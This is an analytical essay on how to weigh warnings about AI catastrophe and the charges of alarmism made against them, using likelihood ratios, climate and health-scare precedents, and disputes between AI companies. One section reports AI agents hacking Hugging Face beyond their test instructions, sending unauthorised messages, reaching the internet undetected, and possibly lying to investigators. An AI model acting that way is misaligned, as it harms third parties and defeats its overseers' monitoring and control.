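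Courts give extra weight to an admission that hurts the person who makes it, and likelihood ratios show why. Suppose a cigarette maker would have a 20% chance of admitting that cigarettes kill if they did, and a 1% chance if they did not. The admission would then be evidence that cigarettes kill, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. Now suppose an AI company gains investors by making its technology sound powerful. It might have an 80% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not. Its warning would then be evidence that the danger is real, with a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 3.

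These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a conflict of interest can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence without making it false. If the ratio is close to 1, the listener should go back to what he believed before the warning. Someone who concludes that the danger must be unreal because Amodei profits from talking about it is wrongly treating the warning as evidence against the danger.

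Most of the participants have interests on both sides:

| Who | Position | How it could help them | How it could hurt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI is dangerous and needs some regulation | A reputation for care, and rules that rivals find harder to meet | The rules would bind Anthropic too, and fear may put off customers |
| OpenAI | Its own agents did something dangerous | Investors may be impressed by what the agents can do | Lawsuits, delays and stricter regulation |
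| Nvidia | Governments should not ban open-weight models | More developers need its chips | Blame if criminals use an open model |
| Safety non-profits | An AI catastrophe is plausible | Donations and attention | Many of their staff could earn more by building AI |

Accusers can cite only the interests that suit their case, so an interest is weak evidence until they have also looked for interests that would favor the other side.

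### Regulatory capture and paid alarm

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting he was afraid of what his company was building. 404 Media quotes him as calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

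Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. For instance, a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year hardly affects a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models.

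The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a long rebuttal a week later and quoted Vice President JD Vance to support his case. In Fortune (2025), the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had a stake in it. Sacks had an interest as well. He made much of his fortune, Gizmodo points out, by investing in technology companies.

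His accusation names a company and can be tested, because anyone can read the laws that Anthropic supported. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This counts strongly against the claim that Anthropic was using that law to crush startups, but it does not rule out a subtler kind of capture. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans, which Anthropic was already doing, so most of the new burden would fall on rivals that were not.

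The letter about open-weight models is a test of Ng's version, and no single interest explains how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to it. If large AI companies were spreading fear to suppress open models, they should have welcomed the chance to restrict them after the attack. Google and OpenAI instead signed the letter defending open models, although OpenAI's reported lobbying against Chinese models partly supports Ng. Anthropic did not sign. Platformer reports that Anthropic has also lobbied for some restrictions, but that Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models as a category.

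Other sceptics describe risk proponents outside the companies as a funded network, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of superintelligence to "particular corridors of power". The funding is real, but the network was hardly secret. For years, the largest donor to AI safety research was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that relied mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and published its grants.

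The comparison with tobacco is still uncomfortable for risk proponents. John Hill amplified scientists who were already sceptical, and a donor who pays sincere people to study AI catastrophe could distort the public's impression in the same way. But the cigarette makers presented their committee as a disinterested search for the truth while using it to protect their sales. A donor who openly tries to reduce AI risk does not deceive anyone about the purpose, though readers should still remember the funding when they count how many researchers are worried.

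*How political blinders hinder thought*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to critics who dismiss AI risk because they regard "tech bros" as political enemies. It argues that people do not find the truth by believing the opposite of what their enemies believe. The point also applies to people who warn about AI risk and reject every argument from Andreessen because he invests in AI.

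### Was the attack on Hugging Face a stunt?

The accusation of a marketing stunt is unusually easy to judge because much of the evidence came out within weeks. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that its own agents had broken in during a test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports a gap of about ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

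Some people immediately suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Some thought it had staged or invented the attack, while others thought the attack was real but described in a way that advertised OpenAI's models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes the second view. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, he compares the announcement to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. He thinks the implicit message is that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments, but he accepts that language models can now break into systems, "as we see here". SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team.

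In his column, Casey Newton called the strong version ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and harmed one of its own partners. He warned that "follow the money" can lead to conspiracy theories, and he compared the accusation to climate deniers' claim that scientists are "in it for the money". He also considered the weak version, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but he doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage. Newton disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

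Newton is right about the staging claim, but his comparison with climate denial is only partly fair. Climate scientists gain little by finding that warming is serious, whereas OpenAI depends on investors who want powerful models, so suspicion of its publicity is more reasonable. He was also answering anonymous Bluesky users, and the one he quotes called the story "basically a marketing pitch", which could mean either version.

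Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, quotes a sharper reply from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles complained that some people will believe any story that sounds cynical enough, and said that no company advertises by announcing that its product sometimes commits felonies. He may be right about the psychology, but companies do sometimes boast that their products are dangerous, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. His stronger point is that this announcement exposed OpenAI to legal trouble, which the GPT-2 announcement did not.

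Even before August, the staging claim did badly on the three questions. It would have required OpenAI's staff to deliberately commit a crime against a partner, or Hugging Face to lie to law enforcement, and nobody named a person who had done either. Hugging Face then published its own detailed report. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This agreed with OpenAI's statement that its models had only been trying to solve the test. Hugging Face also had an interest, since it hosts open models and had used one to defend itself, but it had little to gain from inventing a hole in its own security.

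The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he was puzzled by how OpenAI had failed to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI answered on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an admission that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

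This admission is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's first announcement. A company that wanted to look powerful might announce that its agents were brilliant hackers, but it would be unlikely to invent nearly two months of its own negligence. OpenAI also said it had locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. However, the admission doesn't rule out the weak version of the accusation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and added that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be as capable. Those statements spread the blame and make its own model sound advanced.

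On the same day, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist published their own findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents had thought and done. Several of their findings count against staging:

- The test's instructions told agents to use one specified weakness in the target program and said that other methods would fail, so OpenAI had not asked for what the agents did.
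- The investigators understood that OpenAI had not built the main model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.
- They took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the records of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Someone who had forged the records would have had to make two enormous sets of data agree.

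The investigation was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI supplied both sets of data and could remove any non-public information from the published text. One passage it removed described how the main model was trained and used. A reader would want to know this before ruling out that someone had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

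The investigators could not question the main model either. To read so many records, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A risk sceptic may reasonably take that view into account, but it does not change the number of messages the agents sent.

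Together, the reports make the strong version very unlikely, because OpenAI, its victim and the outside investigators had different interests and all reported an unauthorised attack by agents. The reports do not show why OpenAI worded its first announcement as it did, or whether it would have said anything if Hugging Face had not gone public five days earlier. The evidence for Kayser-Bril's prediction that AI companies play down present harms is mixed, since OpenAI admitted a serious present harm, but only after the victim had revealed it.

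Gary Marcus is sceptical of AI capabilities, but he treats the attacks as real and accuses OpenAI of saying too little about them. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that the company called attacks "interactions" and gave no total, although it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm by its models. His complaint and Thickstun's could both be true, because a company can exaggerate its agents' skill and understate the damage they do.

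Readers of the reports must also rely largely on OpenAI's account of the causes and remedies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the planned repairs, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. METR wants outside investigators to be able to examine whether particular training runs taught agents to misbehave and whether a developer's repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

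## Certainty that catastrophe is coming

Being certain of catastrophe is a sign of alarmism only if the evidence leaves real doubt. For example, a doctor who is certain that a patient with symptoms of rabies will die is not being alarmist, because rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear.

Listeners easily mistake a speaker's frightened tone, or the belief that a catastrophe is likely, close or potentially terrible, for certainty that it is coming. These four things can vary separately, and only how likely the speaker thinks the catastrophe is has any bearing on certainty.

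Someone who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years at 5% is far from certain of catastrophe. Her claim is still alarming because of the stakes. With about 8 billion people alive, her estimate amounts to 400 million expected deaths, roughly five times the toll of the Second World War. She isn't claiming that the danger is close, since a 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 each year. She could express the same view emotionally or calmly.

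### Technopanics

Adam Thierer's framework for recognising panics is mostly about tone and about what frightened people ask governments to do. He developed it from fears about the internet, such as online predators and cyberattacks. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, starts with the fear appeal, whose form he takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton:

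1. Here is a situation that frightens you.
2. If you do A, it will happen to you.
3. So you should not do A.

His example is the argument that violent video games make children violent, so children should not play them. He objects that researchers dispute the link, that other things such as upbringing also affect violence, that children react differently to the same game, and that parents have milder options than a ban.

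A fear appeal that catches on can lead to a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Thierer considers threat inflation its most important ingredient. Activists, researchers, journalists and politicians then reinforce one another's fears in what he calls a fear cycle, until someone proposes a law.

One of Thierer's cases is Gmail, which Google launched in 2004 with advertisements matched to the words in users' emails. Privacy advocates campaigned against it, but by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using it. Thierer's footnote cites a letter from three of those advocates, including Chris Hoofnagle, who later helped write the list of the marks of denialism. Gmail's popularity does not prove that Hoofnagle was wrong about privacy, and in 2017 Google stopped scanning emails to target advertisements.

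Thierer ranks the possible responses to a risky technology from strictest to most relaxed: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience (mainly education and labelling), and adaptation (learning by trial and error). For example, societies adapted to hammers, although people occasionally kill with them. Thierer wants policymakers to establish that the harm is real, compare a rule's costs with its benefits, and look for a less restrictive option before they regulate. Afterwards, they should check whether the rule worked.

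Thierer prefers the relaxed end of the scale because people learn from failure. But he accepts that prohibition may be right for a few things, such as private ownership of uranium, where the harm could be unbearable. Nobody could learn from an AI experiment that killed everyone. Much of the AI dispute is about whether superintelligence is more like Gmail or uranium, and Thierer's framework cannot settle that.

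Some of his objections to fear appeals apply to AI risk better than others. It is fair to ask people who warn of the risk for evidence and for alternatives to a ban. His point that children react differently from one another does not apply, because extinction would kill the resilient ones too. A fear appeal is also not a fallacy merely because of its form, since "If you touch that cable it will kill you, so don't touch it" has the same form and is good advice if the cable is live.

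Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) later applied the framework to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They list several telltale signs: quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator* followed by sympathy for violence against the technology, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. They grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are level-headed.

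None of these signs requires a reader to find out how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is. The statements that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as examples of the panic all concern the end of humanity, but they differ widely in other ways:

| Statement | Probability | When | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Not given | Not given | Dramatic |
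| Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, has met nobody in AI labs who puts the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1% | 1% or more, in the labs' view | Not given | Dramatic |
| The 2023 statement ranks the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war | Not given | Not given | Flat |
| Max Tegmark, a physicist with a new baby, sees a "pretty large chance" that humans will not make it | Large | The "not-too-distant future" | Distressed |
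| Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that survival is "unattainable" | Close to 100% | Not given | Resigned |

Only one of the five statements, Yudkowsky's essay, claimed certainty. He published it on April Fools' Day, but a colleague confirmed that he meant it. The other four described high stakes or used strong language, which a reader could mistake for certainty that catastrophe is coming.

### Checking the words

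In *The new climate discourse* (2008), James Risbey, the climate scientist who distinguished "alarming" from "alarmist", examined six terms that people used about climate change: "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent", "irreversible", "chaotic" and "worse than previously thought". For each, he asked whether its conventional meaning was broadly consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous. He admitted that all six were imprecise, but judged that on balance they were consistent with the science.

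In an interview with Joubert (2020), in *War of Words*, Risbey gave an example of the imprecision: "What is 'rapid'? Relative to what?" A change that takes a hundred years is fast to an oceanographer who studies sea level but slow to a politician who faces an election within five. Risbey said scientists may use strong words if they work harder to supply the context.

His method relies on people understanding a word in roughly the same way. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), who want to develop a glossary for unlikely but severe climate events, warn in *An Up-HILL Battle* that people often merely assume they share an understanding.

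The words "existential" and "imminent" could be checked in the same way for AI. An existential threat is ordinarily a threat to something's survival. US Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "some very knowledgeable people" believe superintelligent AI could "pose an existential threat to the human race", according to LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse*. His statement is consistent with the evidence, because Hinton and Bengio do believe this and Sanders said only "could". The shorter claim that AI is an existential threat is ambiguous, because it could refer to the chatbots now on sale or to future systems. There is no good evidence that the current chatbots could end the human race, and experts disagree about future systems.

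Climate scientists also had trouble defining "existential risk". Joubert reports that the UN climate panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming mentioned the term only in a footnote, which said that the authors could not agree on a definition. Risbey thought that spending too much time on the definition would distract people from the massive disruption that unchecked warming would bring. The definition is harder to set aside for AI, because some researchers also call a permanent loss of human control existential, even if everyone survives.

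*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critical paper, says that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both present superintelligence as an imminent threat to civilisation. "Imminent" fits *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives within three years, better than it fits the book, which gives no date. Experts' forecasts for highly capable AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later, so calling superintelligence imminent is at best ambiguous. Calling extinction imminent goes beyond the evidence. But Christiano can consistently see a meaningful risk of losing control very soon and think that it probably will not happen.

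In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who proclaimed artificial general intelligence imminent wanted to slow the race to build it but sped it up instead. He also thinks their forecasts were badly wrong. His criticism is about timing and leaves open how bad the outcome could be.

Risbey could check his six words against research that most climate scientists accepted. For AI, the result of the same check is more often "ambiguous" because the evidence is in dispute.

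### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, but not that somebody is sure to build one. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone, the overall chance is

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction if someone builds it)

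Someone who put the second factor at 95%, but gave governments a 50% chance of preventing superintelligence, would put the overall risk at 47.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be confident in their book's title without being fatalists, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop. In his bleaker 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave humanity almost no chance overall.

They are extremely confident about the second factor. Soares has publicly put the chance of extinction at 95% or more if development continues on its present course. In their introduction, they defend this confidence by distinguishing hard predictions from easy ones. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go when an ice cube drops into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Likewise, they argue, nobody knows when superintelligence will come or how it would kill people, but the outcome is easy to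 predict.

The ice cube example shows that one can be sure of an outcome without knowing the route to it, but not that superintelligence is such a case. People trust the prediction about ice because they have seen ice melt many times and physics explains why it does, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

The authors also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not understand the threat from Spanish ships until it was too late. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, calls this an "argument from ignorance". The comparison does support the claim that people who cannot imagine how they would lose have no reason to expect to win. The objection would succeed if the comparison were meant to prove the stronger claim that an attack is coming.

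*Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the case for doom a "speculative hypothesis" amplified by a financial bubble, rather than a demonstrated probability. The bubble is relevant to how soon anyone might build a superintelligence, but not to what would happen next. It is also unreasonable to demand a demonstrated probability for an event that can happen only once. But "speculative" is a fair description of a 95% estimate. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The evidence would have to be 171 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and a few cases of chatbots misbehaving are not that strong.

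Another objection is that the argument has many steps, each of which could fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is worried about AI himself, divided a similar argument into six steps in 2021. He asked, for example, whether safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

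0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Yudkowsky objects that people who split a prediction into stages tend to set each probability too low and to overlook ways around a stage that fails. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 multiplied Donald Trump's chances of clearing six hurdles and gave him about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination.

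Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and, using the same six steps, arrived at more than 77%. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, arrived at 0.00002%. The method shows readers where people disagree, but each reviewer still supplies their own numbers.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. His language can be as dramatic as Yudkowsky's. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote him as saying that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", though he called this "quite conceivable", not certain. Hinton's range isn't based on an agreed method either, but it requires much less evidence than Soares's 95%.

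How likely catastrophe is matters for policy. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, by air strikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that such a strike had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed 2 billion people, and that it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by a tenth. The war risk would amount to 200 million deaths on average. The strike would save 760 million lives on average if the AI risk were 95%, but only 40 million if it were 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives, but this leaves out the war they are willing to risk.

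### Certain dismissals

Some people who dismiss these warnings sound equally sure. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "reckless experiments" in pursuit of something he doesn't expect to arrive.

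Great confidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe also needs strong evidence. To go from a 10% chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, someone needs evidence that is 111 times as likely if the sceptics are right as if they are wrong. Andreessen's argument is much weaker than that. He reasons that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone because it is not alive. But OpenAI's agents, which are not alive, attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of an aim that nobody had given them. AI can therefore pursue goals without being alive, though Andreessen may still be right that it will not kill everyone.

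LeCun's doubts about language models are a better argument. If he is right, the danger is probably further off. But he expects machines of another design to reach that level eventually, so his case also depends on engineers building reliable limits into them. That is plausible, but nobody has done it yet, so "complete B.S." overstates how much he knows.

The first half of Newport's title, read alone, would give the wrong impression of his politics. He is certain that superintelligence is a fantasy, but he still wants outsiders to intervene because he thinks the companies' belief in it makes them careless.

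FLICC has no item for certainty that all will be well. A reader who judges sceptics by FLICC and risk proponents by the marks of alarmism will therefore count certainty only against the proponents. It would be fairer to ask anyone whose estimate is close to 0 or 100% what evidence led them to it.

### Prophecies that failed

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it has not come. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected it on 22 October 1844. Some sceptics see this record as a reason to dismiss warnings about AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a statistical version of the argument. Good forecasters begin with the base rate, how often something has happened before. Humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero and any estimate "ought to start from zero". The essay also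 concedes that the past is a limited guide to the future.

The record of failed prophecies of extinction would look the same however great the danger had been. Suppose prophets predict extinction on a thousand planets and are right on 900 of them, where nobody is left to write it down. On the other 100, historians find that every such prophecy has failed, and they may well conclude that prophets of extinction are always wrong. But survivors can never have recorded a correct prediction of their own extinction, so the absence of one from their records has a likelihood ratio of 1.

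Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own long survival as evidence that they face little risk. If they can, the 300,000 years of human history are evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours, but very little evidence about the danger from a machine that nobody has built. A forecaster who took the advice literally and started from a probability of exactly zero would also be unable to change his mind, because new evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

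People survive smaller disasters and can record the correct predictions as well as the false ones. Many predictions of such disasters were badly wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famines killed far fewer. Thierer lists panics over dime novels, comic books and video games, and quotes an article in *The Economist* that adds translations of the Bible into everyday languages. That last example fits poorly, because the translations helped to spread the Reformation, and more than a century of religious wars followed.

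Other predictions came true. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* warned that a major hurricane could flood the city, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of it. A third group is hard to score, because a warning that may have helped prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm if only the disasters that happened are counted. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned most uses of the gases, and the worst damage never happened.

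This mixed record is a good reason to distrust predictions of catastrophe that rest only on the predictor's confidence, but not a good reason to ignore those supported by evidence.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Calm forecasters make mistakes too. Climate sceptics had accused scientists of alarmism for about two decades when, in 2013, Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues tested the accusation in *Climate change prediction*. They reviewed studies that compared the UN climate panel's projections with what had happened since. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had indicated. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon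 as the atmosphere.

They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, they argue, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists may also suffer more for raising a false alarm than for staying quiet. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed, and a *Washington Times* editorial called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

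The panel's 2007 report shows how caution can affect a sea-level projection. The panel had no reliable way to model how quickly the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 without including any future acceleration, and it stated the omission. Within a few years, some individual scientists gave estimates of up to 2 metres. The panel's 2021 report gives a likely range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, depending on emissions, so the 2007 figures now look low and the most dramatic estimates look high.

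Brysse and colleagues also report evidence that does not fit their pattern. The panel's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and its later temperature projections were about right. Several of the studies they reviewed used much of the same data. They acknowledge that the climate may be changing in ways that current models do not yet capture, which could explain the underestimates without any bias among scientists. Their evidence shows that climate scientists understated some important changes. This refutes a general charge of alarmism but does not establish a general rule about how scientists behave.

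They suggest that fear of being called alarmist may have made some scientists understate their findings. If so, people who treat strong language as a mark of alarmism encourage experts to sound calmer than they are. Tone also depends on where a scientist is speaking. Hans-Otto Pörtner, then a co-chair of one of the UN panel's working groups, told Joubert that humanity was driving at full speed towards a wall somewhere on the road ahead, an image he could not have used in the panel's own report.

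The *International AI Safety Report* is a joint text that has to use restrained language, and nobody can yet compare what it says about losing control of AI with what happens. Its calm tone is therefore no evidence that the risk is small.

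## How well such marks have predicted who was right

Doctors evaluate a test for a disease by trying it on people with and without the disease. Evaluating a mark of denialism or alarmism likewise requires trying it on both unsound and sound claims.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the likelihood ratio

The sensitivity of a mark is the share of unsound claims that show it. Its specificity is the share of sound claims that do not. Together they give the likelihood ratio:

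likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Suppose a reader finds cherry-picking in 60 of 100 unsound claims and in 30 of 100 sound ones. The sensitivity is 60%, the specificity is 70%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the reader initially gives a new claim a 50% chance of being unsound, finding cherry-picking in it should raise that chance to 67%. Not finding it should lower the chance to 36%, because the likelihood ratio is then 0.4/0.7, or 0.57.

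How likely a marked claim is to be unsound also depends on how common unsound claims are. *The False Alarm Conundrum* gives the example of the Apple Watch, which warns wearers of an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. Among 1,000 people under 55, about two have the condition, and the watch will almost certainly catch both. If it also gives false alarms to 1% of the others, about ten people, then ten of the 12 alarms are false. The watch's likelihood ratio is about 100, far higher than anyone could expect for cherry-picking as a sign of an unsound claim.

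Several weak marks can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent marks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. But people who demand impossible proof often move the goalposts too, so those two marks partly repeat the same evidence. Longer lists also flag more sound texts. If each of the 31 entries in Cook's table appeared independently in 5% of sound texts, 80% of sound texts would contain at least one, compared with 23% for a list of five.

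The denialism lists can't be used to work out how well their marks separate wrong claims from sound ones, because they don't count how often the marks appear among people who proved right. Their examples give at best a rough idea of how often wrong claims show a mark, and probably an exaggerated one, since the examples were chosen to illustrate it. In 1928 the palaeontologist Edward Berry accused Alfred Wegener of searching the literature for evidence that suited continental drift and ignoring most of the facts against it. Wegener was right that the continents move, so a fair count would have to include his theory among the sound claims that showed the mark of selective evidence.

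### Health warnings from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, compared true warnings with false ones. He took 31 public controversies that the researcher Edward Lawless had described in 1977 and judged them again with decades of hindsight. They included alarms over fluoridated water, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

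Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. They were no more or less likely to be true when their sources, or journalists, had made unusual efforts to get them into the news, so the likelihood ratio for hype was about 1.

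"Twice as often" compares how often each source was right, so it is not a likelihood ratio. The table uses an invented split of the 31 cases to show how to get from that comparison to a likelihood ratio. Only the figures in the bottom row are Mazur's.

| Source of the warning | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists at a recognised institution | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Officials and advocates | 6 | 10 | 38% |
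| All | 18 | 13 | 58% |

This mark counts in favour of a warning. Scientists gave 12 of the 18 true warnings (a sensitivity of 67%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%), so the likelihood ratio is about 2.9. Learning that a warning came from scientists therefore raises the odds that it is true from 18:13 to 4:1. If only one warning in ten were true, the same ratio would raise the chance from 10% to just 24%.

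Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, one of the most important of the period, broke both of Mazur's rules. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers still remembered a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

Mazur's rules have not been tested on new cases. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan was to judge the old warnings with hindsight and then search them for hallmarks of the true ones. Searching 31 cases for enough possible hallmarks will turn up some that fit by chance. Of 20 hallmarks with no predictive value, one on average would pass the usual 5% test of significance. The sample also leaves out warnings that never became public controversies. According to a review in the journal *Choice*, quoted by Mazur's publisher, no comparable study exists of warnings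 that nobody hyped or heeded and that later proved true. In its summary of the book, the publisher also cautions that Mazur's findings cannot provide certainty about today's warnings.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of scares they consider baseless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases and checked them against scientific reviews. They concluded that only four were what they call regulatory false positives.

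| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Much of this result follows from how they define a false positive. A government must have taken measures against the suspected risk, and scientists must later have had at least "high confidence" (67 to 95%) that the risk did not exist.

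The requirement of government action excludes the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a false alarm. Many British parents stopped vaccinating their children, but large studies found no link, and ten of the original article's 12 authors withdrew their support for its findings. The 11 unregulated alarms were not all false, though, since they include the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

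The requirement of high confidence excludes cases in which researchers have found little evidence of harm but cannot rule it out. Safety is hard to establish to that standard. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". They class the idea that nightlights cause leukaemia as undecided.

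If the definition of a false alarm did not require government action, the count could rise from four to as many as 15. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, the count would reach 47. The share of false alarms among the 88 cases could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 53%, depending on the definition and on future evidence. Hansen and Tickner admit that interpreting the literature is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

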